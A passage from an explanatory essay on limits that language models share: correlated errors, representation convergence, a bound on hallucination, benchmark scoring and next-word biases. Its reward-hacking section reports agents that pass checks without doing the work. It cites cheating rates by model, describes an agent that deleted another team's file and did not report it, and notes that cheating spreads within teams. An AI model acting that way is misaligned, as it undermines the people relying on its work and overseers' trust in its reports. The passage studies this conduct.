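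This limit matters most for systems that keep learning while in use. Most developers fix a network's weights before release, and can restart training from fresh weights if the network stops learning well.

### Errors that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares pairs of language models on the questions both got wrong, with 349 models in its largest comparison. Pairs often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. In the most extreme pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. Agreement that close seems more likely to come from an undisclosed common origin than from a general limit of training.

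In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in the MMLU-Pro exam. Each of these questions had nine wrong options. If the models had guessed among them at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If every model picks the same answer and the key marks it wrong, the models may be right, and better models would agree more often on such questions. Models also learn from much of the same web text. Training one architecture on two non-overlapping collections of text would show how much of the agreement comes from shared data, but neither study did this.

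Shared errors make a model more predictable, since other models' mistakes are evidence about its own. They also make models less useful for checking each other. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions will both be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent, but on 5% if half of each model's errors are shared.

Models can also share a weakness without sharing individual errors. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of 85 visual problems, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six leading models solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. The models mostly solved different problems from one another, though some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, which would also explain the weak overlap. The human scores show that the problems are not hard for every learner, but we can't tell from the test whether the models' weakness comes from their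 data, their objective or the way they take in images.

### Similar internal representations

Models might share errors because they represent the world in similar ways. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and co-authors proposed that networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable, even when their architectures, data and objectives differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

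Neighbour overlap is one measure of how similar two networks' representations are. For one photograph in a set of 1,000 with captions, researchers list the ten others that an image network represents most similarly. They then list the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that photograph's caption. If three of these captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 0.3, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

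*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is the main challenge to that hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to convergence. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances of a lucky match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which inputs were paired. After correcting for it, the paper found that larger networks were still more similar in which inputs they placed close together, but hardly more similar in the overall geometry of distances between inputs.

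Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in overall geometry, so they consider the question of global convergence open. All sides accept the result for neighbours. This result is fairly good evidence that data about the same world pushes different networks towards similar groupings, but it doesn't show that networks with similar groupings must fail on the same inputs.

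### Why some false answers are statistically expected

Kalai and colleagues offer the most precise argument for a common limit. They show that a language model that matches its training data well will produce some false statements, even if the data contain none.

Their proof compares writing valid text with recognising it. Take a finite set of plausible texts, and divide it into valid texts V and errors E. The training distribution p gives all its probability to valid texts, and the trained model gives each text x a probability q(x). Now use the model as a classifier that accepts x as valid if q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Test it on a mixture that is half training text and half errors picked at random. If m is the share it misclassifies, then

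probability that the model writes an error ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose the classifier accepts a share s of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of these errors with a probability of at least s.
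2. Suppose it rejects a share r of the training text. The model must then give the rejected texts a total probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones among them account for at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors.
3. Add the two amounts. Since 2m = s + r, this gives the inequality.

The bound matters most for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the facts are random and independent, the rate of false answers is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. That share estimates how often new examples will contain facts missing from the training data. The exact bound, which holds with 99% probability, is that share minus three terms: δ, a small term for the number of wrong options, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is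 the number of training examples. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, the minimum rate of false answers, before subtracting δ, is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million.

The proof assumes error-free training data but nothing about the optimiser or the architecture. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real data to make the problem worse. The result is informative only when δ is small. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss as the probabilities of all accepted texts are scaled up or down together, so training that reaches a minimum of the loss should make δ small.

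A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration, for example by always answering "I don't know". Reinforcement learning can also reduce calibration, as it did in GPT-4, so the bound may have little bearing on a finished product. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies a different setting, in which an algorithm sees ever more examples and only has to stop making errors eventually. For any countable collection of languages, some algorithm can do this, so false output is not inevitable for every learner with unlimited data and this goal.

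Kalai and colleagues attribute the false answers that survive later training to how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure, its expected score from answering is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should decline.

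Different developers' models handle uncertainty differently. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions when unsure, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer and gave more false answers.

### Differences in cheating rates

The differences are even larger for cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without properly doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using and did not report it.

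| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small gaps between models mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the full range, from 0.8% to 62.8%, is too wide to be due to chance. Developers train all these models by broadly similar methods, so gradient descent and next-word prediction do not determine the rate. Even among Google's models, the rates differ almost eightfold. We can't tell from the tests which part of the training made the difference, because developers keep most of those details secret.

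The tendency to cheat may still be common. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. We would expect this from reinforcement learning, because if a checker can't distinguish a cheat from a real solution, both earn the same reward and training doesn't favor the real one.

How often agents cheat also depends on their surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When agents had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A developer who measured agents only when they worked alone could badly underestimate how often they would cheat in a team.

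### A predicted limit of next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted a weakness of language models from their training objective, then tested for it. It argued that a network trained to predict internet text would do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports results from GPT-4 that fit this prediction. The model counted letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29, a rarer number in text. It decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words.

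*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which had also learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. Earlier models also did much worse on rare versions of common tasks, but this gap had almost disappeared in o1, which formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. The gap returned on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order.

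o1 is two years old, and the newer evidence is less direct. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on counting identical items. A typical model was almost perfect up to about 50 items, and then its accuracy dropped suddenly. The best model's limit was 627. Beyond a model's limit, many wrong answers were round numbers. A strong model can therefore count both 29 and 30 items correctly and show a bias toward round numbers only at higher counts. People who lose count also guess round numbers, so this bias need not come from next-word prediction. Turning on step-by-step reasoning left the median limit unchanged across 77 pairs of otherwise identical models.

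In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No answer was better than another, but each model favored some shifts, and these differed between models. The training objective may explain why such preferences exist, but the differences between models must come from something else, such as their data or later training.

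The original prediction therefore got the direction of the effect right, but it could not give the size of the effect after a change in training. Starting with next-word prediction also does not confine a model to familiar problems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematics problem in one attempt in May 2026.

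### Recipe, data or any learner

| Limit | Most likely source | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of plasticity | Plain gradient descent on changing tasks | Giving little-used neurons new random weights |
| Better results on likely answers | Next-word objective | Reinforcement learning, in part |
| Cheating | Rewards that a cheat can also earn, and later training | Better checks and training; the rate varies widely |
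| Shared wrong answers | Probably shared data | Different training data, though this is untested |
| Shortcuts | Data that fit more than one rule | Examples that separate the rules |
| False answers about one-off facts | Finite data | Looking facts up, or declining to answer |

Only the last two apply to any learner with finite data. A person who has never come across someone's birthday can't work it out either, but can decline to guess. Loss of plasticity is the best-supported limit of gradient descent itself, and a small change to the method prevents it in the cases tested.

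It is less clear whether two other possible limits apply to networks trained by gradient descent in general. If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents of language models' scaling laws are fixed, the limit would come from the softmax function and the network's shape, so it would not necessarily apply to robots or game-playing agents. Adversarial weakness is the strongest candidate for a limit shared across domains because it appears in vision, speech and Go, but no experiment has yet separated the effect of gradient descent from the effects of data and architecture.
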